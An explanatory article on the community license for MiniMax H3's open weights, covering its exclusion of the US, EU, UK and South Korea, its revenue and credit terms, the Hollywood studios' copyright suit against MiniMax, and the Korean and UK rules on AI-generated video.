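# MiniMax H3's regional license exclusions compared with earlier open-weight licenses

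## What are open weights, and what does a license on them do?

MiniMax H3 is a video-generation model from MiniMax, an AI company in Shanghai. MiniMax launched H3 on 31 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights within days. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. H3's weights appeared on 2–3 August with a license that grants no rights in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

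MiniMax started in 2022 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Baptista, who covered the launch for Reuters, counts the company among China's "AI tigers", well-funded startups that compete with the country's technology giants and with American developers. MiniMax built two earlier generations of video models, Hailuo 01 and Hailuo 02, but H3 is the first whose weights it has let anyone download, as Rob and Rolland noted in *MiniMax H3 Day-0 Support in ComfyUI* (2026). ComfyUI is a program for running image and video models on one's own computer.

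MiniMax did not list the four jurisdictions when it launched H3 in July. It wrote in its launch post only that it would open the weights "subject to applicable laws and regulations". The Chinese press reported the release on the morning of 3 August. A short notice from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* (2026), is time-stamped 10:55, when it was still the evening of 2 August in New York.

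### What MiniMax published

H3 takes a combination of text, images, video and sound and makes clips of four to 15 seconds with stereo sound. In the model card, the technical description that accompanies the model, MiniMax limits each request to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, and to 12 files in all. In an example from the launch post, a user supplies a clip with a certain camera movement, a picture of a character and a recording of a voice, and asks in one sentence for the character to sing in that voice while the camera moves the same way.

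The system's central component is a Transformer with 33 billion parameters, the type of neural network behind most current language models. About 13 billion of those parameters are in branches whose results a user can compute once and store, so a machine that only runs the model does not need to load them. MiniMax released them anyway so that developers could train the model further. A model made from another model's weights, by further training or by compression, is a derivative.

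The full system has three modules, and MiniMax published the weights of one:

- H3-Base generates the clip and its sound at 768p, meaning that the shorter side of the picture has 768 pixels. MiniMax released it in two versions, one for text prompts and opening or closing frames, the other for reference material.
- H3-Context-IR works out how the user's text and files relate to each other and rewrites them as a long, structured description that H3-Base can follow. It stayed on MiniMax's servers. According to the model card it depends on several hosted models and services.
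- H3-Regenerate-2K feeds the 768p clip and the original material back into the model to produce a sharper 2K version. It stayed on the servers too, though MiniMax promised to release it once it was ready.

The parts of H3 that MiniMax did not release affect quality. MiniMax calls one of them, H3-Context-IR, critical to the final result and offers written guidance for people who want to build a substitute. Local users therefore get 768p at most and have to prepare the prompts themselves, as The Decoder pointed out in *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI*.

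The 2K gap lasted less than three months. On 28 October, researchers from Nvidia and MIT published Open-H3-Regenerate-2K, which does the same job on the user's own hardware and goes up to 4K, according to 东方财富网's *一周两项开源成果，英伟达、Pika接连“深挖”MiniMaxH3*, a column on a Chinese investors' site. The team left H3's own parameters unchanged and trained only a small add-on, which nobody outside MiniMax could have done through an API.

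H3 was a strong model when it came out. According to *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026), a report by the technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西), it stood first on 3 August in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking for editing video with sound. Its Elo score, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons, was 1130, ahead of Gemini Omni Flash, HappyHorse-1.0 and Wan 2.7. The Decoder also reported that H3 placed second for text-to-video and third for image-to-video, and that no open model had topped an AI video ranking before. If Artificial Analysis tested H3 through MiniMax's own service, with the hosted modules running, the downloadable files alone may rank somewhat lower.

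### Downloading weights and calling a hosted API

Customers of a hosted API (application programming interface) use the model without having a copy of it. They send a request, MiniMax's servers run H3, and the finished clip comes back. MiniMax sees each prompt and reference picture before H3 runs, knows which account sent them, and can log or refuse the request. The model card describes automated moderation of text, images and video that may block material suspected of being unlawful, pornographic or infringing. MiniMax acknowledges that the filters sometimes block acceptable material and miss material they should block. When the law changes, the company can update the filter for all customers at once.

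Someone who downloads the weights as a folder of files can run H3-Base without any contact with MiniMax. Rob and Rolland wrote that their version works on a 3060, a consumer graphics card. The download doesn't include the moderation on MiniMax's servers. If a developer packs a filter in with the weights, the user can delete it.

Further training can also remove any restraints built into the model. On H3's page at Hugging Face, the site where MiniMax published the files, the developer of an "uncensored" version of another video model, LTX 2.3, asked whether the rules allowed doing the same to H3. Nothing in the files required the developer to ask. MiniMax also cannot recall copies. If the company deleted the files from Hugging Face, existing copies would still work, and their holders could pass them on.

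MiniMax uses this difference to explain why it sells its API worldwide but excludes some territories from the license for the weights. According to its *Q&A About License*, MiniMax can enforce protections for minors, copyright measures and content controls on its own servers, but not after the weights leave its infrastructure. This description of the technology is correct. A developer of open weights can restrict their use only through the license and a check at download, such as a gated repository that releases files only after the user logs in or accepts terms.

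The license also applies only to the files. Atlas Cloud, which sells hosted access to video models, tells its customers that the H3 community license covers the model as released on Hugging Face, and that someone who has never downloaded a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) has not accepted the license. Atlas Cloud has an obvious interest in that reading, but Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI and the official reseller of MiniMax's commercial licenses, draws the same distinction. According to its *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), a subscription to Comfy's cloud service includes commercial rights to the clips, and a separate license is only for people who run the models on their own hardware.

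### What a license permits

A license is permission to do what the owner's rights would otherwise forbid. Copyright, for example, lets the owner of a work stop others from copying it, changing it or handing it on. The owner (the licensor) can allow some people (the licensees) to do some of those things on certain terms. Publishing a file where anyone can reach it does not by itself give that permission. Comfy advises customers that the open weights let anyone download the models, but the license is what makes commercial use of the local output legal.

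A license covers whatever the licensor defines it to cover. For MiniMax-Text-01, an earlier language model, MiniMax defined this broadly to include the algorithms, the trained weights and the code for running, training and fine-tuning the model. Copyright in computer code is well established, but lawyers still disagree about whether it extends to weights.

The central sentence of a license is the grant, which states what the licensor permits, to whom and where. A reader quoted a typical one, from Meta's license for its Llama 4 models, on the discussion forum of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source. The comment appears beneath the OSI's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. Meta gives the user a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, distribute and modify the models. But for the models that handle images as well as text, Meta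 adds that these rights "are not being granted to you" if you live in the European Union or your company has its principal place of business there.

That addition is a territorial clause. Meta's clause depends on where the user lives or where the company is based. A licensor can also make the clause depend on where somebody runs the model. MiniMax's clause starts from a defined term, "Excluded Territories", which Shinku quoted in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, a Hugging Face discussion about whether Americans could use H3.

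A limit on the grant is different from a promise by the user, although both look like prohibitions. 江 (2026), in *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权*, reports that MiniMax requires commercial products that use H3 to display the model's name. If a studio in Singapore leaves the name off its product, it has permission to use the model but has broken a promise that came with the permission. A studio in Lyon has no permission even if it displays the name, because the grant excludes France. Its legal position is about the same as if MiniMax had put the files online without a license.

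What MiniMax would have to show against each of them differs accordingly:

- Against the Lyon studio it needs a right in the weights, copyright being the obvious candidate, that the studio violates by copying or running them. If the law gives MiniMax no such right, then the studio never needed permission, and withholding it has no effect.
- Against the Singapore studio it can rely on an agreement. For that it has to show that the studio accepted the terms, but a contract can bind the studio even where copyright in the weights is doubtful.

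Real licenses combine permissions with promises from the user. A licensor can make the permission depend on the promise, so a user who breaks the promise also loses the permission. It can also add a promise to a territorial limit. MiniMax seems to have done this, since Atlas Cloud quotes a clause that prohibits using H3 or its output (the clips it produces) outside the permitted territory.

Anyone the license does not cover can still request a separate one. MiniMax accepts applications from the four jurisdictions, and 江 reports that the Nvidia project built on H3 operates under this kind of authorization.

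### Open-source licenses and community licenses

An open-source license meets the ten criteria of the Open Source Definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). Criterion 5 in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) reads: "The license must not discriminate against any person or group of persons." The OSI explains that it wants the greatest possible variety of people to be able to contribute, so it allows no license that locks anybody out.

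A territorial clause fails this criterion. The people and companies of the European Union are a group, and the clause excludes them because of where they are, whatever they intend to do with the model. Under the OSI's commentary, a license may not incorporate even the export restrictions that the United States and other countries put on some software, though it may warn users about them and remind them that they must obey the law. A licensor who defended a territorial clause as an adaptation to local law would be making a similar argument. It could tell European users to comply with European rules and still have an open-source license, but it could not refuse those users. Uncertainty about future regulation, which is part of MiniMax's explanation, is a weaker justification for a restriction than an actual legal ban on exports.

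Even without the territorial clause, H3's license would fail criterion 7, which requires that the rights apply to everyone who receives a copy, without an additional license. 江 writes that eligible users within the permitted territory may use H3 free of charge for research and business, but a user whose commercial products and services bring in more than $20 million a year must first get MiniMax's written authorization.

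This is a community license, meaning a developer's own terms for open weights, which are free for most users but include restrictions that an open-source license does not allow. MiniMax benefits commercially because outsiders adapt the model to new hardware and build tools for it at no cost to the company, which can still sell permission to its largest potential customers. Comfy, which earns money from the paid licenses, says on its page that anyone who runs MiniMax models locally for commercial work needs one. That is hard to reconcile with 江's account that use below the threshold is free, although the same page gives the $20 million threshold correctly for MiniMax's music model.

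MiniMax calls H3 an "open-source release" in the model card but describes its license as "open-weight" in the Q&A. Headlines from Yicai and Zhidongxi used the Chinese word for open source. The OSI has fought Meta's similar use of the term for years, accusing the company of "open washing" and of redefining "open source" for its own benefit. "Open weights" is the more accurate name for H3 because it refers only to the availability of the files, not to who may use them. One developer on Hugging Face disputed even that description, complaining that the weights were "not meaningfully open" if many of the people MiniMax had advertised them to could not legally run them.

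## What does the MiniMax H3 license forbid?

MiniMax published H3's weights in August 2026 under the MiniMax H3 Community License Agreement. The agreement's appendix, Exhibit A, lists prohibited uses.

Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License* reviews the agreement as it stood on 5 August and quotes many of its key sentences. Atlas Cloud sells hosted access and recommends it as the safer way to use H3, so its advice is less reliable than its quotations.

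### The territorial clause

Section I.5 defines the Excluded Territories as the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. The rest of the world is the Applicable Territory, and the license grants rights only there. Section V.4 forbids licensees to "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" H3 or its outputs outside the Applicable Territory. MiniMax repeats this as the first prohibited use in Exhibit A.

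Under this wording, permission depends on where somebody uses the model. Unlike Meta's Llama 4 clause, section V.4 doesn't mention where the user lives or where a company is based. A Korean developer may run H3 on a laptop in Tokyo, but Atlas Cloud reads the clause as forbidding a Japanese developer from running it on a rented server in Frankfurt.

Remote use is harder to classify. If someone in Paris controls a server in Singapore, the model runs in the Applicable Territory, but the user and the screen showing the clip are in France. The user probably still violates V.4, because it covers displaying outputs as well as running the model.

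MiniMax's statements on Hugging Face read more like a rule about where people are based. In them, MiniMax tells "US-based persons" and persons based in the other three territories to apply for a license. A Texan company with a studio in Mexico would not need to apply under the text of V.4, but might think it did after reading the statements. The agreement would normally take precedence over an informal explanation.

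Shinku also pointed out that Hugging Face, where anyone can download the files, is an American company. Another user replied with a link to MiniMax's Q&A, which doesn't address this. MiniMax needs no license to upload its own model there, but a developer who uploads a modified version does, and V.4 does not allow distribution in the United States. If uploading to Hugging Face counts as distribution in the United States, the most common way of sharing a modified model breaks the license, wherever the developer lives.

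### Clips made with H3

The ban also covers outputs. Atlas Cloud gives the example of a studio that renders an advertisement in Singapore and then shows it in Berlin. The studio had permission to run the model, but showing the advertisement in Germany breaks the license. For an agency with international clients, this may be a bigger obstacle than the ban on running H3, because the agency can easily rent a server in a permitted country but still can't show the output to audiences in an excluded one.

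Taken literally, the rule affects more than advertising. A video on a public website is visible in all four territories unless the site blocks visitors from them, so a hobbyist in Brazil who posts an H3 clip on a global platform may be displaying it in the United States. MiniMax does not address this in its Q&A. One commenter asked whether people in excluded territories need a formal license just to post research outputs, and why the application form was on a third-party site. MiniMax answered only the second question.

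MiniMax has a weaker legal basis for controlling clips than for controlling weights, because in section VI.4 it "claims no rights over the Outputs you generate". If MiniMax owns nothing in the clip, it can't treat the Berlin broadcast as a violation of its property and can only hold the studio to the promise in section V.4. The German broadcaster never accepted the license, so it has made MiniMax no promise unless the studio obtained one from it.

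### Duties toward other users

Section V.2 requires licensees to bind every downstream user to the protections in section V and Exhibit A. A company that builds a video editor on H3 therefore has to include the territorial ban in its own terms of service. It is less clear whether a broadcaster that only receives a finished clip counts as a downstream user.

Section III.1 also requires licensees to give a copy of the agreement to every third party who receives H3 or uses products related to it. For example, Unsloth's *MiniMax H3 GGUF*, a download page for compressed versions of the model, lists MiniMax's agreement as the license and includes the full text with the files.

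Compressing the model or training it further doesn't remove the restriction. The developer of a derivative owns it under section VI.1, but the territorial limits still apply to the developer and to the derivative's users. Outputs such as clips are not derivatives under section I.11, so they have to be mentioned separately in V.4.

Section V.5 also requires licensees that run commercial services to build, test and periodically review safeguards against abuse, provide a channel for reports and suspend repeat violators. MiniMax thus relies on licensees' promises about safeguards in the permitted territories, although it says it excluded the other four partly because compliance is hard to ensure after release.

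One component of H3, Qwen3-VL-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, is available under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license without territorial limits. H3 uses it to turn the user's text and pictures into numbers that the video model can process. A user in an excluded territory can download and run the original Qwen model without asking MiniMax, though it doesn't generate video.

### Revenue, credit and liability

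Several further conditions apply inside the Applicable Territory:

- **Revenue.** The $20 million threshold is in section IV.1. Licensees above it request MiniMax's written authorization by email.
- **Credit.** Section IV.2 requires a prominent "MiniMax H3" in the user interface of any commercial product or service that uses the model. Atlas Cloud takes this to mean an app or website, not each finished film, but acknowledges that this is its own interpretation. Section III.3 encourages licensees to add "Powered by MiniMax H3" and a label saying that AI made the content, without requiring either.
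- **Training other models.** Section V.3 bars licensees from using H3 or its outputs to improve any other AI model.

Licensees also bear nearly all of the legal risk. MiniMax provides the model "as is", with no warranty that it owns everything in the model or that the model infringes nobody's rights (section VII.2). Users are responsible for their outputs (VI.4). If a third party brings a claim against MiniMax because of what a licensee did with H3, the licensee must defend MiniMax and cover its losses, an obligation known as an indemnity (VI.3). For example, if a studio in Jakarta made a clip with a famous cartoon character and the character's owner sued both the studio and MiniMax, the studio would have to pay for MiniMax's defense as well as its own.

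Customers of the hosted API get roughly the opposite arrangement. According to Atlas Cloud, MiniMax's platform terms require it to defend customers against claims that their use of the service infringes a patent or copyright, and to pay any resulting judgment or settlement up to a cap. Customers must notify MiniMax promptly, let it control the defense, assist it, stay current on their fees and keep within the agreed use. The terms don't cover trademarks, people's likenesses or claims that arise from the customer's own data. The last exclusion could matter a great deal for H3, because users often supply the pictures, voices and clips it works from.

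Section IX names the licensor as Nanonoble Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company, rather than MiniMax's Shanghai company, and puts disputes under Hong Kong law in Hong Kong courts. MiniMax usually contracts through Nanonoble abroad. MiniMax (2025) named it as the other party in the terms for its paid subscriptions, and MiniMax's *Public Summary of Training Content for general-purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, lists it as the provider of the M3 language model.

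### Applying for a license from an excluded territory

People in the four territories can ask MiniMax for a formal license through an online form. According to MiniMax's Q&A, the company reviews how the applicant wants to deploy H3, confirms that suitable compliance controls and safeguards are in place, and then may authorize the use. Drawing on a South China Morning Post report, 박 (2026) similarly writes in *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한* that MiniMax says it considers the developer's purpose, deployment method, compliance arrangements and safety measures.

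Ryan Lee, head of developer relations at MiniMax, made getting access sound much easier. When a developer on Hugging Face asked what an individual hobbyist would have to demonstrate, Lee linked to the form and wrote "apply will auto get access". Atlas Cloud concludes that the process is effectively self-service.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile. In another statement, MiniMax says it will grant licenses to applicants who "commit to implementing" robust controls, and a form could collect that commitment and approve it automatically. But MiniMax promises in the Q&A to confirm that the controls exist, and software can't do that from a few text fields. Lee may have meant only that applicants would get access to something quickly, with a review to follow. If approval really is automatic, MiniMax gets a record of who asked and what they promised, but the form doesn't keep out anyone willing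 to fill it in.

One commenter asked how MiniMax would verify that applicants were not going to misuse the model, and predicted that only companies would comply. The form also seemed designed for companies. It required the company's full legal name, and a developer asked Lee what a hobbyist without a company should enter for the authorization to cover them personally. A license covers the licensee it names, so someone who invents a company name to complete the form may get a license that covers no one.

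Comfy began reselling commercial licenses for H3 in late August, which opened a second route. It has two plans:

- Professional is a fixed monthly subscription for up to 10 users and includes the distilled versions of the model. Distillation trains a faster version to imitate the original.
- Enterprise is an annual contract with no limit on users, and also includes the undistilled weights.

Comfy publishes no prices. Both plans allow buyers to train the model on their own characters or products and to use it for clients' projects. Neither allows them to resell H3 or run a service that gives others access to it.

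Comfy describes the licenses as available globally and says that everything a customer generates is the customer's "to use, sell, and ship". If so, a studio in Los Angeles or Paris can pay for permission that the community license does not grant. Comfy's description mentions neither the excluded territories nor a review of safeguards. A European buyer would therefore have to check that the contract lifts the ban in V.4, including the part about outputs.

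### Whether small companies have to pay

Comfy's claim that all local commercial use of H3 requires a paid license conflicts with the $20 million threshold in section IV.1. Comfy's announcement mentions no threshold, and ComfyUI Wiki's *Comfy Is Now the Official Reseller of MiniMax H3 Commercial Licenses* (2026) accordingly describes the weights as free for non-commercial use only.

The license text suggests that smaller companies can use H3 commercially for free. Section IV.1 requires authorization above $20 million, and that threshold would have no purpose if every commercial user needed authorization. Section IV.2 sets out how licensees should credit H3 in a commercial product, which also makes sense only if some of them may sell one.

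MiniMax's earlier licenses support the same reading. Its license for the language model M2.7 allows non-commercial use but requires prior written authorization for any commercial use. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of license texts, lists it as the *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*. So MiniMax already had a non-commercial license in 2026 and chose different terms for H3. Comfy itself interprets MiniMax's music license, which has the same threshold, as allowing free commercial use below it.

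Comfy's statement seems to be wrong for companies in the Applicable Territory with less than $20 million in revenue, because a reseller's help page can't withdraw a permission that the licensor has given in writing. The statement is right for larger companies and for commercial users in the four excluded territories, who have no rights under the community license whatever their revenue. Comfy may have had those customers in mind. MiniMax could settle the matter with one sentence, but as long as its official reseller contradicts the license, a cautious small studio in Singapore may well pay for permission it already has.

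The community license's regional exclusion has no exception for non-commercial use, so ComfyUI Wiki is also wrong to say that anyone can run and fine-tune H3 for free for non-commercial purposes. A student in Seoul who makes clips for fun needs MiniMax's authorization, just as an advertising agency there does. Comfy's plans are for commercial users, so the student's only option is the application form, which has a field for a company name.

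### Music 3.0 and H3-Image

MiniMax says in its Q&A that the exclusions are temporary and mean "not yet". It promised to keep reviewing the list of territories and to announce any changes to the license. By early December 2026, it had apparently announced none for H3. The licenses for its later models are better evidence of its thinking.

The community license for Music 3.0, a music model whose weights MiniMax released in August 2026, is similar to H3's but apparently has no territorial clause. Comfy's summary lists the same revenue threshold and the same duties to credit the model and maintain safeguards, and mentions no excluded territories. According to the summary, the Apache 2.0 license often attributed to Music 3.0 applies only to Qwen3-8B, the model from which MiniMax developed it.

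The license for H3-Image, which MiniMax released on 10 November, excludes the same four territories as H3's, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026). TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images* (2026) describes a model that generates pictures from text and edits existing ones.

In its August Q&A, MiniMax explained the H3 exclusions by contrasting video models with text and code models, which it said faced simpler regulation. The exclusions also cover H3-Image, which makes still pictures, so the policy is evidently not limited to video. It may extend to visual models in general, or just to H3 and models made from it, since MiniMax describes H3-Image as "built on H3". The license for a future MiniMax image model not built on H3 would help show which explanation is right. MiniMax lists the H3-Image license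 on Hugging Face as a separate agreement with its own name, so lifting the exclusions in one model's license would not lift them in the other's.

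## Why did MiniMax exclude the US, EU, UK and South Korea?

MiniMax said it excluded the United States because of a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios, and the EU, the UK and South Korea because their rules on AI-generated video are unsettled. The lawsuit is serious, but it's less clear how much the exclusion helps MiniMax defend itself. The regulatory reason is vaguer, because MiniMax named no British or South Korean law.

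### What MiniMax said

MiniMax gives two versions of its explanation in *Any License Question Ask here!*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face. In the shorter one, it writes that the US exclusion "stems from our ongoing generative video copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios" and attributes the other exclusions to "ongoing regulatory evolution". On X, MiniMax's Ryan Lee also gave the litigation as the reason for excluding Americans.

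MiniMax gives a longer explanation in its license Q&A. It lists four areas in which new rules could affect video models: people's likenesses, copyright, content safety and responsible deployment. It names the EU AI Act and refers to "similar regulatory uncertainties" in the UK and South Korea. For the United States, it cites changing AI regulation as well as the lawsuit, so the two explanations don't quite match.

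MiniMax says it had to choose between waiting until every jurisdiction had clear rules and releasing the weights immediately with a limited territory. It could also have licensed H3 everywhere and required users to follow local law. MiniMax would presumably answer that it can't check whether they do, since it gives that reason for treating released weights differently from its hosted API.

For example, ByteDance added safeguards to its Seedance video platform after a copyright dispute with the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). ByteDance could do this because it runs the platform.

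MiniMax describes the limit as "not yet", but has set no date or condition for lifting it. When a developer asked for a realistic timeline, Lee did not give one. The end of the lawsuit would be a natural time to reconsider the US exclusion, but there is no obvious equivalent for the EU, UK or South Korea.

### The studios' lawsuit

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in the federal court for the Central District of California on 16 September 2025, filing a *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025). They had sent MiniMax a letter of complaint 20 days earlier and said they received no substantive reply. The defendants are MiniMax; Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology, the Shanghai company behind it; and Nanonoble, the Singapore company that later became the licensor of H3. If the H3 license covered the US, Nanonoble would be licensing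 the model to Americans as a defendant in this case.

The complaint is about Hailuo AI, MiniMax's subscription service for making images and videos. MiniMax advertised it as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The studios make two main allegations:

- **Training.** MiniMax copied their films and television programs without permission to develop the models behind Hailuo.
- **Outputs.** Hailuo produces recognizable copies of their characters on request. A subscriber who typed a short prompt for Darth Vader, for example, got a downloadable video of him with MiniMax's branding on it.

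The studios first claim direct infringement, meaning that MiniMax itself made and distributed the copies. In case the court decides that the subscribers made them, the studios also claim two forms of secondary infringement, either of which would make MiniMax responsible for what its subscribers did. Vicarious liability requires that MiniMax could supervise the infringement and profited from it, while contributory liability requires that MiniMax knowingly encouraged or assisted it.

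In much of the complaint, the studios argue that MiniMax could easily have prevented the copying. Hailuo already refused prompts for violence and nudity, and by default it rewrote users' prompts before generating anything. The studios say MiniMax could have used the same controls to protect their characters, as some competitors do, but chose not to.

They want damages and MiniMax's profits, or statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work that MiniMax willfully infringed. They also want an injunction to stop MiniMax from infringing further and from offering Hailuo without suitable copyright protection. If they proved willful infringement of 100 works, the maximum statutory damages would be $15 million, about a fifth of the $79 million in revenue that MiniMax reported in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The complaint's lists of works are explicitly incomplete, so the eventual number could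 be much higher.

On 19 December the judge threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed since the filing (Levy, 2025, *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*). The studios answered on 24 December and the case continued. MiniMax, which was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, denied the allegations in its listing document (MLex, 2025, *MiniMax rejects Hollywood copyright claims as it pushes for Hong Kong IPO*).

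In April 2026 the defendants asked the court to dismiss the claims. The Shanghai company argued that an American court had no jurisdiction over it, according to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* (2026). Nanonoble argued that a character isn't protected just because it appears in a registered film. Its other arguments are in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims* (2026), a post on a blog that follows AI copyright cases:

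- The training took place outside the United States, where US copyright law doesn't apply.
- The studios relied mainly on 52 videos that their own lawyers had made with Hailuo, and a copyright owner can't infringe its own copyright.
- A recent Supreme Court decision involving the internet provider Cox ruled out contributory liability.

In May the defendants added that the studios had identified no scraping or copying in the United States and had only speculated that scraping was "highly likely" to have involved American servers. They also said that users choose what is in each clip, as MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble push for dismissal of studios' US copyright case* (2026) reports.

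Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. rejected the motions on 22 May. He wrote that the studios "plausibly allege" widespread and intentional infringement, both direct and secondary, according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), he found that an application to register the name MINIMAX as a US trademark was enough to establish jurisdiction at this stage. He also found that the characters were distinctive enough for copyright protection and that the lawyers' sample videos made it plausible that Hailuo readily produces infringing images. He let the contributory claim proceed because MiniMax had allegedly used the studios' characters in its advertising.

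In a ruling of this kind, the judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. The ruling doesn't settle whether MiniMax infringed anything. The studios still have to prove their allegations, including what MiniMax trained on and where.

At the end of August, MiniMax reported in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that some of its subsidiaries were defending "several" intellectual property cases. MiniMax said it could not predict whether it would win or what damages it might owe, so it set no money aside. The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits of the studios' claims by early December.

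Neither side appears to have mentioned the H3 weights in a court filing, and the studios don't seem to have commented publicly on the weights' release. The complaint was filed ten months before H3 came out. The link between the lawsuit and the license therefore rests on MiniMax's own explanation, which is plausible but untested in court.

### How the exclusion could help MiniMax in court

US copyright law generally covers only acts in the United States. MiniMax has used this principle to defend its training, and licensing H3 to Americans would have made that defense harder to use for the model, because Nanonoble would have expressly permitted people in California to copy and run it there. By withholding permission, Nanonoble can say that it authorized no use in the United States.

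This also helps explain why the license bans clips as well as weights in the excluded territories. If someone in Singapore makes a Spider-Man clip and a website shows it to people in Los Angeles, that display may infringe US copyright even though the model ran in Singapore. A ban on the weights alone would not have covered that.

The exclusion may also help MiniMax defend against a claim that it encouraged infringement. In its March 2026 Cox decision, the Supreme Court held that a company isn't liable merely because it knows that some customers infringe. In their separate case against Midjourney, an image generator, Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal argue that companies that intentionally promote infringement remain liable, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. MiniMax could point to the H3 license as evidence that it didn't promote American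 use.

But the studios would probably look for something more specific than the release of a general video model. *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, by another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, describes a claim against Nvidia over its toolkit for training language models. The claim survived because of scripts that allegedly downloaded a dataset containing the plaintiffs' books, not because of the toolkit as a whole. By the same reasoning, an H3 advertisement featuring Spider-Man would be a greater legal risk to MiniMax than releasing the weights, and a territorial clause would not remove that risk.

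The strongest legal reason for the exclusion may be the injunction the studios are seeking, which would stop MiniMax from offering Hailuo without copyright protection. If MiniMax had meanwhile licensed an unfiltered video model to Americans, the studios could have used the release to argue that the company would not restrain itself without a court order, and that the harm was irreversible because no court can recall downloaded files. They could also have cited it as evidence of willfulness, which raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work.

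Several facts limit these benefits:

- The API is still open to Americans. They can make the same clips through MiniMax's servers, which is the kind of use the studios sued over.
- The training claims are unaffected. If MiniMax unlawfully copied films to train its models, it did so before anyone accepted a license.
- The judge has already found jurisdiction on the basis of a trademark application, which the H3 license doesn't change.
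- MiniMax put the weights on an American website. A court might treat that as distribution in the United States whatever the license permits.
- MiniMax licenses Americans on request, as it reportedly did for the Nvidia project.

The API arguably exposes MiniMax to more liability for outputs than the weights do, because MiniMax's own servers make the clips. When someone runs H3 at home, MiniMax's argument that users choose the content is much more convincing, and a vicarious liability claim would be weaker because it depends on supervision and profit. The Q&A could help the studios with their vicarious claim against Hailuo, since MiniMax says there that it can enforce copyright measures on hosted services.

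The studios would also find it harder to prove infringement by people who run H3 themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports that claims about outputs probably require a separate comparison for each clip. Randall McCarthy, an intellectual property lawyer, notes in the article that a user may change an AI-generated picture before using it. The studios can look for Hailuo clips on MiniMax's public pages and ask for its records, but MiniMax has no records of clips made with downloaded copies of H3.

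MiniMax would have closed its API to Americans first if it only wanted to reduce its legal exposure, but it had strong financial reasons to keep the API open. It earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China. It doesn't report American revenue separately, but more than half of the 11 million monthly users of Talkie, its companion app, were in the United States in 2024, according to zhangxinyue (2025). MiniMax loses some goodwill and outside development work by withholding free weights, but it would lose paying customers by closing the API.

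### South Korea's rules on generated video

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, six months before MiniMax launched H3. Companies that offer generative AI to Korean users have three duties under the Act that matter for video:

- They must tell users in advance that the product or service uses generative AI.
- They must label what it produces as AI-generated.
- If the sound, pictures or video could pass for real, they must make this clear enough for users to recognize. For artistic work they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil it.

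The Act also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a representative there. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. MiniMax faces much larger sums in the American lawsuit.

A developer of open weights can reasonably worry about labels, because local users can remove the code that adds them. But the labeling duties apply to businesses that offer AI products, not to people who only use them. If a company in Seoul built a video editor on H3, it would have to label its clips regardless of what MiniMax did.

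MiniMax could also have required Korean users to label clips as AI-generated, which the H3 license only encourages licensees to do. That would have matched the Act more closely than excluding every Korean user, including those to whom the Act's labeling duties don't apply.

Other Korean laws punish harmful uses directly. Making a sexual deepfake of someone without consent is a crime, and possessing or watching one has also been a crime since 2024. Election law bans realistic AI-generated campaign videos in the 90 days before a vote. These laws apply to the people who make or spread the clips, whichever model they use. A developer might worry that prosecutors or victims would also try to hold it responsible, but MiniMax didn't say this was its concern.

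### The UK's rules on generated video

The UK had no general AI law when MiniMax released H3. The rules that affect generated video are spread over several acts:

- Under the Online Safety Act 2023, sharing an intimate image of someone without consent has been a specific offence since January 2024, including when AI made the image. Online platforms have had to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content since March 2025.
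- The same act requires services that publish their own pornographic material, including AI-generated material, to check users' ages. That duty began in January 2025.
- The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create, or ask someone else to create, an intimate image of an adult without consent. The government brought this into force in February 2026.

Here too the duties fall mostly on the people who make the images and the companies that run services. MiniMax runs its own service and kept its API open in the UK, so excluding the UK from the license for the weights doesn't free it from those duties.

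"Uncertainty" more fairly describes British law on likeness and copyright. People in the UK have no general right to control the use of their face or voice, and in a consultation that began in December 2024, the government asked whether it should do more about digital replicas. The UK's copyright exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research, and Parliament required the government to report on AI and copyright by March 2026.

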